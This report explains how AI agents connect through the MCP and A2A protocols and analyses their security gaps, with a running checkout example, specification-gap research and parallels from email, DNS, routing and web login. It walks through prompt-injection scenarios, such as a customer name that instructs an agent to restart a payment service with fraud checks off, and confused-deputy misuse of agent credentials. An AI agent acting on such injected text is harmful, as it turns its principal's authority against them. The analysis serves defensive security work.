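# Security and Oversight of AI Agents That Communicate Through Open Protocols

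## How AI agents communicate through shared protocols

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, acts through other software and reacts to the results. For example, an agent asked why a website is slow can query the site's logs and use the results to choose its next query. Agents therefore need connections to other software, and sometimes to agents that other companies run. Many of these connections now use two open standards, which any developer may implement. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, links an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent find another and give it work.

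An agent connected through a shared protocol interprets whatever text it receives and may act on it using its own credentials. This causes most of the difficulty in securing and overseeing these connections.

### Why agents need a common protocol

Without a standard, every pairing of an agent with a tool needs its own connector, so ten agents and fifty tools need 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each of the sixty programs needs only one implementation, for a total of sixty. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes this as a reduction from N × M to N + M. The same problem arises when agents work with other agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chain and financial services repeatedly had to write custom integration code for each new vendor.

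The idea of a common language for software agents goes back to the 1990s. A common language saves work, but a gap in its specification affects every program that follows it faithfully.

### The checkout example

An engineer at an online shop notices that the checkout has become slow. She asks the company's agent to find out why and to fix it if that is safe. This agent is an orchestrator, which means it splits up a job and delegates the parts to other agents. It delegates the diagnosis to a specialist agent at another company. The specialist examines the shop's performance data and then asks to restart the production service that takes customers' payments.

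The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, in this case the engineer and, ultimately, the shop. Each handover from one agent to the next is a hop, and the hops from the principal to the agent that finally acts make up a delegation chain. The chain here is short, but nothing prevents the specialist from lengthening it by delegating part of the work to a third agent.

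### One A2A exchange, from discovery to termination

Lotfi and colleagues divide a complete A2A exchange into six stages, starting with discovery. The orchestrator fetches the specialist's Agent Card, a structured text file that normally sits at a fixed location on the specialist's domain but can also come from a private registry or a line of configuration. The card lists the agent's name and provider, its addresses, the login methods it accepts and its skills, each with a description and sample prompts (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). All of this information is self-reported, and a cryptographic signature on the card is optional. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for builders, Ghumare (2026) compares the sample prompts to product copy because other agents read them when choosing where to send work.

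The orchestrator then authenticates itself, or proves who it is, by one of the methods on the card. It might present an API key, which is a fixed secret, or a token, which is a digital credential that states what its bearer may do. These credentials travel with the network connection and cover only that connection. If the specialist later calls a third agent, it logs in there as itself.

The orchestrator starts the work by sending a message made up of one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. The specialist may answer a simple question directly. For anything longer, it opens a Task, which is the A2A record of one piece of delegated work. Each Task has its own identifier and a state that changes as the work proceeds. A context identifier groups related Tasks and messages into one conversation, so a follow-up about the same slow checkout can build on the earlier exchange.

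While the specialist works, the orchestrator can follow the task by asking for its state at intervals (polling), by keeping a connection open for a stream of updates, or by registering an address to which the specialist sends notifications. If it does none of these, it usually waits without updates until the task ends or pauses, even if that takes twenty minutes. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 1.0.0, is inconsistent about this default. Its description of the send operation requires an immediate return, but a later passage on configuration makes the call wait by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare treats waiting as the actual default and suspects it is behind many complaints about calls that time out.

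The specialist's request to restart the payment service belongs to the fifth stage, interruption. The task pauses, and its state shows that the specialist needs an answer or a credential from the orchestrator. The orchestrator can refuse, consult the engineer, restart the service itself, or give the specialist a credential to restart it. The task resumes after the orchestrator replies, and the specialist can interrupt it again any number of times.

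In the last stage, termination, the task reaches a final state and accepts no more messages. Its outputs, such as a written diagnosis, arrive as artifacts. The table uses the checkout example to illustrate the definitions in Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a developer reference, and in Ghumare's guide. A ninth value, UNSPECIFIED, stands for an unknown state.

| Task state | Type | In the checkout example |
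|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | Active | The specialist has acknowledged the request |
| WORKING | Active | The specialist is examining performance data |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | Interrupted | The specialist has asked whether it may restart the payment service |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | Interrupted | The specialist needs a credential before it can continue |
| COMPLETED | Terminal | The specialist has finished successfully |
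| FAILED | Terminal | An error has ended the work |
| CANCELED | Terminal | The work has stopped early, for instance at the orchestrator's request |
| REJECTED | Terminal | The specialist has declined the task |

These states are nearly all that the orchestrator learns about how the work is going. A2A is based on opaque execution, which means that agents cooperate without showing each other their reasoning, memory or tools. The orchestrator sees only the card, the task's progress, and whatever messages and artifacts the specialist sends. This makes commercial sense because a company can sell its agent's services without revealing how the agent works, and customers don't have to adapt to its internals. But, as Lotfi and colleagues object, the protocol then gives the client no way to verify what the other agent did with the client's data or credentials. COMPLETED means only that the specialist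 has reported success, so the shop has to measure for itself whether the checkout is any faster.

### One MCP tool call

Suppose the specialist wants the response times of the checkout database over the last hour. The monitoring system that stores them is accessible through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The application that runs the specialist's model requests a list of tools from the server, which returns the list with a description of each tool in ordinary language and the format of the arguments it expects. The application places the list in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The model then writes a call that specifies a metrics tool, the service "checkout", and a period of one hour. The application sends the call, the server runs the query, and the application adds the results to the context. The model reads them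 and plans its next step.

Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are data for the agent to read, and prompts, which are reusable templates.

Since the revision of 28 July 2026, each request carries its own protocol version and the identity of the client software, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes. Earlier versions set up a session first. The tool's name is also in a header outside the body of the request, so a gateway can refuse a call to a restart tool without parsing the body. A gateway is a server that agent traffic passes through so that someone can check, log or block it.

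The revision also changed how a tool gets input during a call. The server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users for confirmation before a query deletes data. Depending on how the developer built the client, either a person or a model may supply the answers.

### How the two protocols combine

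MCP is usually described as vertical, connecting an agent to its tools, and A2A as horizontal, connecting peer agents. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* illustrates this with a car repair shop. A customer describes a rattling noise to a manager agent over A2A. A mechanic agent reads error codes from a diagnostic scanner over MCP, then asks a supplier's agent over A2A whether a part is in stock. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant where a manager agent reads its inventory through MCP and collects quotes from supplier agents through A2A. Separate protocols then handle the checkout and the payment.

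In the checkout example, the shop sends its request to the specialist over A2A, and the specialist reads the metrics over MCP. If the orchestrator agrees to the restart and performs it itself, it will probably use MCP to call the shop's own deployment tool. In that case, a complete record of the A2A traffic would include the discussion of the restart but not the restart itself.

Lotfi and colleagues say the critical difference is trust, because the host application fully controls MCP servers, whereas A2A agents are autonomous peers. This description fits a connector to a company's own database better than it fits the MCP servers that firms such as Figma and Zoom operate for outside users. With those servers, the host decides which calls to make but can see no more of what happens on the other side than an A2A client can. A2A agents can also resemble MCP tools, since the A2A project suggests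 that an agent could offer a simple, well-defined skill the way an MCP tool does. Anyone judging a connection should therefore check who runs the server or agent on the other side before considering which protocol it uses.

### Releases, adoption and alternatives

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, on 23 June. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new branch of the Linux Foundation. A2A 1.0, the first stable version, came out on 12 March 2026, and the large MCP revision followed on 28 July. On 17 August, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. By 12 November, according to Rijo, A2A had reached version 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

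Software lags behind the specifications. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, puts the gap at four months for the A2A project's JavaScript toolkit, which reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026. Many field names in guides from 2025 are now wrong, and a client that doesn't state its version is treated as using the older version 0.3.

MCP is clearly in very wide use. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a more cautious figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. It also reports more than 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's Claude models. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly.

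The evidence on A2A is harder to interpret. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. Huawei has adopted it to connect Celia, its operating system's assistant, to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way, which lets users start a message or call through Celia.

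The developer Marc Dougherty is less impressed, writing in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (2026) that usage remains low although many frameworks support the protocol, and that the most advanced multi-agent work still takes place on a single machine. The two accounts are compatible because an organisation can support a standard long before much traffic depends on it. An assistant that talks to apps on one vendor's phones also operates in a more controlled setting than that of the checkout example. None of these figures measures how many tasks pass from one company's agent to another's.

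One alternative is AGNTCY, which Cisco created and contributed to the Linux Foundation. It lets agents discover and communicate with each other, and one of its founders now regards A2A as the layer that carries the messages. In the open-source Agent Network Protocol (ANP), agents identify themselves with decentralised identifiers. The owner of an identifier proves control of it with a cryptographic key and needs no central registry. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), from the standards body Ecma International, defines a common format for messages in ordinary language and other media, between agents or between agents and people. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol was a fourth alternative until it merged into A2A in August 2025.

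### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They put text into material that an agent will read, and the model follows it as if its principal had given the instruction. In the checkout example, an attacker might place an order under a customer name that contains an instruction to restart the payment service with the fraud checks switched off. The shop's software writes the name into an error log. The specialist legitimately fetches the log, and its model reads the instruction along with the timings. Web pages, tool descriptions, Agent Cards and artifacts from other agents can all carry such text.

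The confused deputy is an older problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority for them. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in 1988, with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where a computer system kept its billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The access check passed because the compiler was allowed to write there.

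An attacker can easily put an agent in the compiler's position, because agents take requests in free text and hold their own credentials. The orchestrator has the right to restart the shop's payment service, but the attacker and the specialist do not. If the planted sentence steers the specialist's diagnosis, and the specialist presents the restart to the orchestrator as its professional advice, the orchestrator ends up using its valid credentials to carry out the attacker's plan. A false claim can have the same effect without an injected instruction, for instance if the specialist's operator lies about what the data show.

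### Three questions about the restart

Propagation is the spread of injected instructions through normal messages. The planted sentence started in the shop's own log, reached the specialist over MCP and returned to the shop over A2A, and every message along the way was valid. Propagation can continue past the orchestrator, which may put the specialist's advice into its instructions to the next agent.

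The specialist cannot independently trace the restart to a principal, because it can identify the shop's orchestrator but has only the orchestrator's word that an engineer made the request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes the same limit at the cloud data company Eon, which moved three parts of an assistant behind A2A. Eon's engineers found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (a checkable record of where a result came from) for a second person to check the answer. They would still choose A2A again. Even a perfect record of identity would not establish whether "fix it if safe" covered a restart.

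Opaque execution hides the specialist's tool calls from the orchestrator, and the engineer sees only what the orchestrator shows her. A2A has an operation for cancelling a task, but the specification does not guarantee that cancellation will succeed, and the operation applies to only one task at one agent. If the specialist has already given part of the work to a third company, the orchestrator may have no indication that there is another task to cancel.

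## Which protections a specification requires and which it leaves optional

Specifications use a few capitalised words to show how binding each rule is, and the internet standards community fixed the meanings of these words in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Two programs can therefore both comply with A2A but offer very different protection.

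### How to read a specification for security

A review of a specification can start by listing the protections that the connection needs and finding the strongest word that the specification attaches to each. Protections with no rule at all are easy to miss, so it helps to search the text for words that ought to be there, such as "owner" or "principal". It also helps to record who has to follow each rule, since a duty on the server may not protect a client that has picked the wrong server, and whether the rule sets a standard or leaves the developer to set one.

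A company can then ask what harm the other party could do if it were hostile but obeyed the rules. It is worth asking this twice, first assuming that the other party does only what MUST requires, and then assuming that every optional safeguard is also on. Some of the harms possible in the first case would be prevented by a SHOULD or a MAY, and the company can demand those safeguards from its partner in a contract. It needs its own controls for any harm that is still possible in the second case.

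The table applies this procedure to version 1.0.0 of the A2A Protocol specification. Authorization decides what an authenticated caller may do.

| Protection | Strength in A2A 1.0 | What a compliant but hostile party could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transport | MUST in production; SHOULD for the client's check of the server's certificate | Run a properly encrypted server and misuse whatever arrives there |
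| Authentication of requests | MUST, by a method that the server's card declares | Log in under its own name with a valid account |
| Card signing | MAY for the signature; SHOULD for the client's check of it | Sign a card that contains false claims |
| Authorization checks | MUST on every request, within limits that each agent defines | Use everything that a loose policy allows |
| Ownership of conversations | No specific rule; a general MUST covers "tasks and other resources" | Enter another client's conversation, if the server checks only tasks |
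| Identity across hops | Absent | Request a credential without showing which agent wants it, or for whom |

In the checkout example, the specialist could follow every rule in the table and still keep a copy of the shop's data or ask for an unnecessary restart.

The authorization row shows that a MUST can guarantee little. A server has to check every request, but it may set the limits by user, role, project, organisation or anything else. An agent complies whether it shows all of a customer's tasks to every employee of that customer or shows each employee only their own. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a card can also state which permissions each skill needs, so an agent could require a stronger permission for restarts than for diagnosis.

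If a client does verify a card's signature, it must follow the specified steps and reject expired or revoked keys. The Agentic AI Foundation guide for builders calls an unsigned agent card "a suggestion".

### How A2ABreak searched for gaps

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues examined the whole A2A specification in a similar way. They assumed that every party follows each MUST and SHOULD and enables every MAY feature, including card signing. Their attacker has a valid login, sends only messages that the protocol allows and cannot break encryption. It may act as a client, a server or an agent in the middle of a chain. They counted a gap only if it defeated a security goal that the specification sets and no MUST, SHOULD or MAY rule prevented the attack.

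The researchers used language models for most of the extraction. One pass over the text collected definitions, such as data types and task states, and another collected sentences containing words like MUST and SHOULD. The researchers merged the results, had each statement verified against the source, and reviewed the output by hand between stages. This produced 929 statements. Many only list the fields a message needs, and 283 describe a state or a change of state.

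From those 283, the researchers built a finite-state machine, a model that lists every state an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. The raw version had 38 states and 245 transitions, and removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions. A language model could then search the state machine for transitions that lacked a permission check, or states that an attacker could reach without following the proper steps.

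Five runs of this search produced 17 distinct candidates. An automated check tested whether each attack could be traced through the model and whether a rule would block it, and it rejected one candidate. The first three authors then reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and overturned four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. The 73.3% precision is the share of the 15 non-duplicate candidates that were confirmed as gaps. For comparison, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the model of states. Two runs produced nine candidates, all of which failed the same verification, mostly because the attacks broke rules that Claude had overlooked.

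| Stage | Gap | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent can advertise skills that it lacks |
| Discovery | Trust in signing keys | A card can specify where clients fetch the key that verifies it |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | A client can enter another client's conversation |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream can keep sending updates after a client loses access |
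| Task execution | Integrity of artifact chunks | A client cannot verify an output that arrives in pieces |
| Task execution | Concurrent access | A task can change between a permission check and the action that follows |
| Task execution | Unverified notification address | A client can direct notifications to an address that it doesn't control |
| Interruption | Amplified authorization scope | An agent can gain wider authority during a task |
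| Interruption | Identity loss across hops | Later agents cannot verify the original principal |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents can wait for one another in a loop |
| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task can wait forever |

The authentication and termination stages had no confirmed gaps. Circular delegation and the missing timeout can cause problems without an attacker. For example, if nobody answers the specialist's question about the restart, no rule ends the task. Lotfi and colleagues consider context injection and identity loss the most severe gaps. They reported both to the A2A project, whose steering committee is working with them on changes.

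### How far to trust the eleven findings

The confirmed gaps are easy to check because each involves particular clauses. The researchers needed about 15 minutes or less per finding. For false skill claims, context injection and identity loss, they also wrote formal models that a computer can search exhaustively. In these models, each attack succeeded with A2A's existing protections and failed once the researchers added their proposed fix. This is good evidence that the fixes work as intended, although the models depend on the researchers' own reading of the rules.

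That reading is open to dispute for context injection. Lotfi and colleagues say the mandatory authorization checks apply only to operations on tasks. The A2A Protocol text names only task operations, but its opening sentence extends the duty to "tasks and other resources", and another sentence requires a check on every request. A strict reader could conclude that a server already breaks the rules if it lets one client into another's conversation. The wording is still a problem because developers can reasonably disagree about what it requires.

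The GitHub user amit-raut reported in *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that version 0.3.25 of the project's Python toolkit accepted a context identifier without checking who owned it, and proposed a fix. This is some evidence that the same weakness has occurred in real code, although that version predates A2A 1.0.

For the other findings, Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification and attacked no running system, so they don't show how many deployed systems are vulnerable. Developers may have added their own protections. For instance, WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) describes a new feature of the Java toolkit that lets a server control each user's access to tasks. The claim that A2A had received no systematic security analysis is fair only for the specification itself, because Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) had already tested multi-agent A2A systems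 with six attacks in *A2ASecBench*.

The accuracy figures also need careful reading. No outside expert reviewed the candidates. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real gaps that a method finds. The reported precision and F1 score are consistent only if recall is 100%. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's gaps, so 100% recall can mean only that the automated check discarded none of the candidates that the authors later confirmed. The search may have missed many gaps. The failure of all nine baseline candidates is striking, but it comes from two runs of one model.

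### A broader comparison of four protocols

Seven months earlier, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, which lets agents negotiate their own message formats. They collected threats from published research and protocol documents and grouped them into failures of access control, the software supply chain and reliable operation. They then identified twelve protocol-level risks and assessed the likelihood and impact of each during creation, operation and updates.

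Such ratings depend on the raters' judgement, whereas a reader can check an A2ABreak finding against the clause it concerns. But the broader method covers dangers that A2ABreak excludes by design. A2ABreak assumes that everyone complies fully, while real developers often leave out recommended checks. The broader method also covers protocols, such as Agora, that offer little to examine clause by clause. According to Anbiaee and colleagues, Agora's design assumes that participants cooperate and defines no explicit threat model.

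MCP doesn't require clients to verify which provider a tool belongs to. In one part of their study, Anbiaee and colleagues connected several servers at once and measured how often a tool from the wrong provider ran under different rules for choosing between tools. This gives other researchers a specific claim to test, and the same approach would suit several of A2ABreak's findings.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

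MCP has gone through the process that A2A may now be starting. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers had in mind a single application talking to a server program on the same computer. The first version, in November 2024, had no authorization framework, so anyone who put a server on the internet had to devise their own. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the revisions since then.

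In March 2025, MCP adopted a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give one program access to data in another without sharing a password. An authorization server checks the user's identity and issues a token, which the program sends to the server that holds the data.

The June 2025 revision of the MCP specification required clients to specify which server they wanted a token for, so that any other server could refuse the token. Before that, a malicious MCP server could obtain a token meant for another service and use it there.

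The November 2025 revision recommended an alternative to Dynamic Client Registration, the existing method for registering a client with each new authorization server. Under the existing method, the server has little means of checking the name a client gives. Under the alternative, the client publishes its details at a web address that also serves as its identifier, so the server can at least see which domain is responsible for the client.

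In July 2026, the maintainers formally deprecated Dynamic Client Registration and added a defense against the mix-up attack. In this attack, a client uses several authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them tricks the client into sending it a login code issued by an honest server. To prevent this, the honest server includes its identifier in its response, and the client checks that identifier against the one it recorded earlier before using the code. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. A smaller change makes clients declare their application type, because authorization servers had been rejecting legitimate logins from desktop and command-line programs.

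According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, authorization servers SHOULD include the identifier, and clients MUST validate it when it is present. Under this rule, a client has nothing to check if the server leaves the identifier out. The wording is weaker than the maintainers' announcement, which describes the comparison of identifiers as closing the mix-up hole. A company that relies on this protection should confirm that its authorization server sends the identifier.

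All four revisions share a larger limit. MCP requires no authentication by default (Kale, 2026, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*), so the rules on tokens and identifiers protect only servers whose operators choose to use authorization.

### What the stateless design leaves to developers

Before the July 2026 revision, an MCP server could attach information to its session with a client. This made large services awkward to run because, as Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) explains, they needed a shared store of sessions or had to send each client back to the same machine. The revision removed sessions, so any copy of the server can now answer any request.

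A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, a piece of text that identifies the stored information. For example, when the specialist starts a long search of the checkout logs, the monitoring server returns a handle, which the specialist's model reads and includes in the next call. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

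However, an attacker may be able to make a model reveal anything it can read. Kale warns that someone could use prompt injection to obtain a handle, or to plant one, without contacting the server. The headline about a stolen credential overstates this real danger. A stolen handle is useful only if the server accepts it from anyone who presents it. A server that checks whether the authenticated caller owns the handle will refuse it. Since there is no longer a session to check once at the start, developers have to make this check on every request and tie long-running work to a user's identity.

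### The case for leaving choices to implementers

Both protocols prescribe little, for sensible reasons. The A2A specification treats agents as ordinary business software that relies on established web security. A bank, a small shop and a hospital already decide who may see what in different ways, so a single permission model would fit few of them. For a similar reason, an MCP proposal on long-running tasks leaves the link between a task and its owner to servers' "existing bespoke permission models", and adds that many servers cannot make such a link at all. A requirement to check permissions would also be hard to test, because someone who sees only the messages cannot tell whether a server did so before it answered.

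The Tasks extension that came out of this proposal, which is separate from A2A's Tasks, lets an MCP server return an identifier for a slow job, and the client uses it later to collect the result. The accepted proposal said that servers MUST check, on each request, whether the client has permission to access the task. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the security company Mindgard, reports that this rule was missing from the published extension. Mindgard searched the text for words including "auth", "principal" and "owner" and found none. Under the published rules, anyone who obtains a task identifier may be able to read the result, answer the task's questions or cancel it, and a server that allows this still conforms to the extension.

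Mindgard concludes that someone probably dropped the permission rule from the published text by accident, and has reported this to the maintainers. The difficulty of testing does not explain the omission. The maintainers had excluded the rule from their conformance tests because it was unobservable, but they had also excluded the rule that task identifiers must be hard to guess, for much the same reason, and that rule was published. The file was still a draft at the end of July, although the release announcement presented Tasks as an official extension.

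MCP's core rules arguably fill the gap, since they require servers to validate access tokens and to take all necessary steps to keep data from unauthorized parties. Mindgard reads this as a rule about whether a token was issued for the server in question, which would leave open whether one user may fetch another's task. The disagreement closely resembles the one over "other resources" in A2A. A developer who followed the official six-step guide to the extension would build a server that never checks who owns a task.

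The maintainers' argument therefore justifies letting servers choose how to check permissions, but it does not justify omitting the requirement to check them. Under A2A's rule for tasks, a server MUST check access but defines its own permission model. The rule missing from the MCP extension had the same form, and restoring it would not force any company to change how it organises permissions.

A server can decide by itself who owns a task, but no company can carry identity across hops alone. For the engineer's identity to pass from the shop through the specialist to a third company, every agent on the way has to pass on the same information, and the last one has to know how to verify it. A2A allows companies to agree on an extension for this purpose. An agent can mark the extension as required, and must then reject clients that don't support it. AGNTCY notes that, under the project's guidance,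 an extension must not bypass an agent's main security controls, and agents should treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted. An extension would protect only those chains in which every company has adopted it.

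## What email, domain names, routing and web login show about security added later

A2A leaves card signing and the passing of identity across hops to the companies that use it, and the protocol is too new to tell how many will do either. Email, domain names, internet routing and web login are older, and all started with gaps in how one party checks another. Engineers later specified a fix for each, which most operators were free to ignore. Their history gives a rough estimate of how often organisations turn on optional protections, and what persuades them to do so.

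### Email

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982, when the network linked a small number of institutions that largely trusted each other. The sending server supplies the sender's address, and the original protocol gave the receiver no way to check it, so anyone could send a false invoice that appeared to come from a supplier. The 2001 revision of the standard described email as inherently insecure for this reason.

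The fix came in three parts. With SPF (2006), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (2007), the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a key that the domain publishes. Both checks can pass for a domain other than the one in the "From" line, which is the only one most readers see. DMARC, which EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis* dates to 2015, requires at least one of the two to pass for the visible domain. It also lets the owner publish a policy for messages that fail: "none" requests no action, "quarantine" usually sends them to the spam folder, and "reject" asks the receiver to refuse them.

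Many domain owners have left their DMARC policy at "none". *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, by Berezin, reports a scan of the million most popular domains on 18 July 2026 that found 458,467 with a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of those, or about 22% of the whole list, asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, by Chenard, reports higher figures from August for roughly the top 100,000 domains, where 58.1% published a record and 64.0% of those enforced it. Chenard heads a company that works on email authentication, but the two results are compatible, since more popular sites probably have more staff to manage email.

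Publication of DMARC records rose after Google and Yahoo set rules for bulk senders in 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. According to DMARC Report (2026), a vendor's blog, EasyDMARC counted 523,921 domains with valid records in 2023 and 858,782 in 2025. But Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists no penalty for keeping that policy. Berezin found that the share of publishers who enforce DMARC had fallen slightly over the previous month. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, sets the policy to "none" and gives no address for reports, so it doesn't stop forged mail and the domain owner receives no reports of it.

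Domain owners have reason to hesitate over a strict policy, because it can disrupt mailing lists and can block a company's own invoices if the company has forgotten to authorise the service that sends them. The reports are meant to reveal such problems before the owner tightens the policy, but Chenard found that 20.7% of publishers had no address to receive them.

### Domain names

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name, such as a shop's web address, into the numerical address of a server. A resolver, often run by the user's internet provider, looks up the answer and keeps a copy for later. Early resolvers accepted the first reply that appeared to match their question, and they checked little more than a 16-bit number to decide whether it matched. In an attack called cache poisoning, someone who guessed the number could plant a false address in the resolver's stored copies, and the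 resolver would then direct everyone who looked up that name to the attacker's server.

Steven Bellovin published a paper in 1995 on how to use false DNS data to break into computer systems. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky showed a fast way to poison a resolver with such data. The attacker asks the resolver for many invented names within one domain and sends forged replies to each question, guessing the identification number that a real reply would carry. If a guess is wrong, the attacker can try again immediately with another name, and one correct guess can redirect the whole domain. Software makers responded by randomising a second number, the network port, which made guessing much harder and required nothing from domain owners.

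DNSSEC, a more complete fix, reached its current form in 2005. The domain's owner signs its records, and the operator of the level above, such as .com, publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key. A resolver follows these fingerprints up to the root of the system and rejects a record if the signature doesn't match.

*Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia Pacific, reports that DNSSEC validation had reached 36% and secure delegation 7% in 2025. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* explains that validation measures how many users' queries go through a resolver that checks signatures, which is mostly the internet provider's choice. Secure delegation measures how many domains have signed their records. A lookup is protected only if both sides take part, so quoting the 36% alone makes DNSSEC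 seem much more common than it is.

The owner of a domain signed with DNSSEC has to replace its keys periodically and, for one kind of key, have the parent domain update the key's fingerprint at the right moment. A mistake makes the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. In CircleID's sample of 905 domains, which its author selected by sector, 33.8% of government domains had DNSSEC, compared with 20.4% of those belonging to the largest cloud companies and 2.9% of those belonging to sports brands. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that technical skill isn't enough unless someone is responsible for maintaining the keys.

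Automation removes much of this work. The domain's operator publishes the new key details, signed with the old key, and the operator of the level above retrieves them. Several national registries, including those for .ch, .cz and .se, already do this. For .com, which has 159.4 million domains, the same automation needs approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system.

### Routing

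The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025) describes BGP's model as "trust by default". A network that announces another network's addresses, by accident or on purpose, can receive traffic meant for that network. In 1997, faulty announcements from one small provider disrupted much of the internet. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and took it offline for much of the world.

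The repair is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), specified in 2012. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce the block. Other networks compare announcements with these statements and drop any that conflict.

Far more organisations sign their own routes than check the routes they receive. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes matched a signed statement, but only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points were behind networks that dropped invalid routes. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* cites a later count by the network operator Hurricane Electric, which found that 67% of routes were signed by 26 July. Signing carries little risk, while an operator that starts dropping routes may cut off its own customers.

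Counting networks gives a lower figure for checking. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) used a block of addresses that the research team controlled. The team gave selected checking servers a false statement that made its own announcement look invalid, then observed which networks could no longer reach the addresses. Of 21,827 networks, 2,942 (13%) were protected. Only 1,127 did the filtering themselves, and the rest were protected because a larger network that carried their traffic filtered for them. Filtering by a modest number of networks can therefore protect many others. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many major networks reject them.

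A few organisations can also change the signing figures quickly. China's national registry raised coverage there from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, mostly through statements for the country's largest providers. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) estimated that as few as ten organisations could raise worldwide coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for the newer IPv6 addresses.

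RPKI checks only which network a route claims to start from, so an attacker can pass the check by putting the rightful network at the start of a forged path. BGPsec, a separate standard, has each network sign its step in the path, but *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as essentially undeployed. Any network on the path that doesn't take part strips out the signatures, so early adopters gain almost nothing. An A2A extension for carrying identity across hops would have the same weakness.

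### Web login

OAuth 2.0, which many sites use to let people log in with an account from another company, had much better protection from the start. Its 2012 specification already relied on encrypted connections. The site sends the user's browser to the login provider, which sends the browser back with a short-lived code, and the site exchanges the code for a token. The designers mostly expected a fixed relationship between a site and its provider, but sites later offered several providers, one of which might be malicious.

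In 2016, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz built a mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers. While using it to try to prove that OAuth met its security goals, they found four attacks. One was the mix-up attack, which MCP began to guard against only in July 2026. In another, one type of redirect caused the browser to forward the user's password to the site they were logging in to, which should never see it. They then proved that OAuth met its security goals with fixes for all four attacks.

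A 2022 standard specified how a provider can identify itself in its response, a defence that MCP later adopted. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main technical standards, issued a fuller set of best-practice rules. They require clients that use more than one provider to have a defence against mix-up attacks, and they forbid the dangerous redirect.

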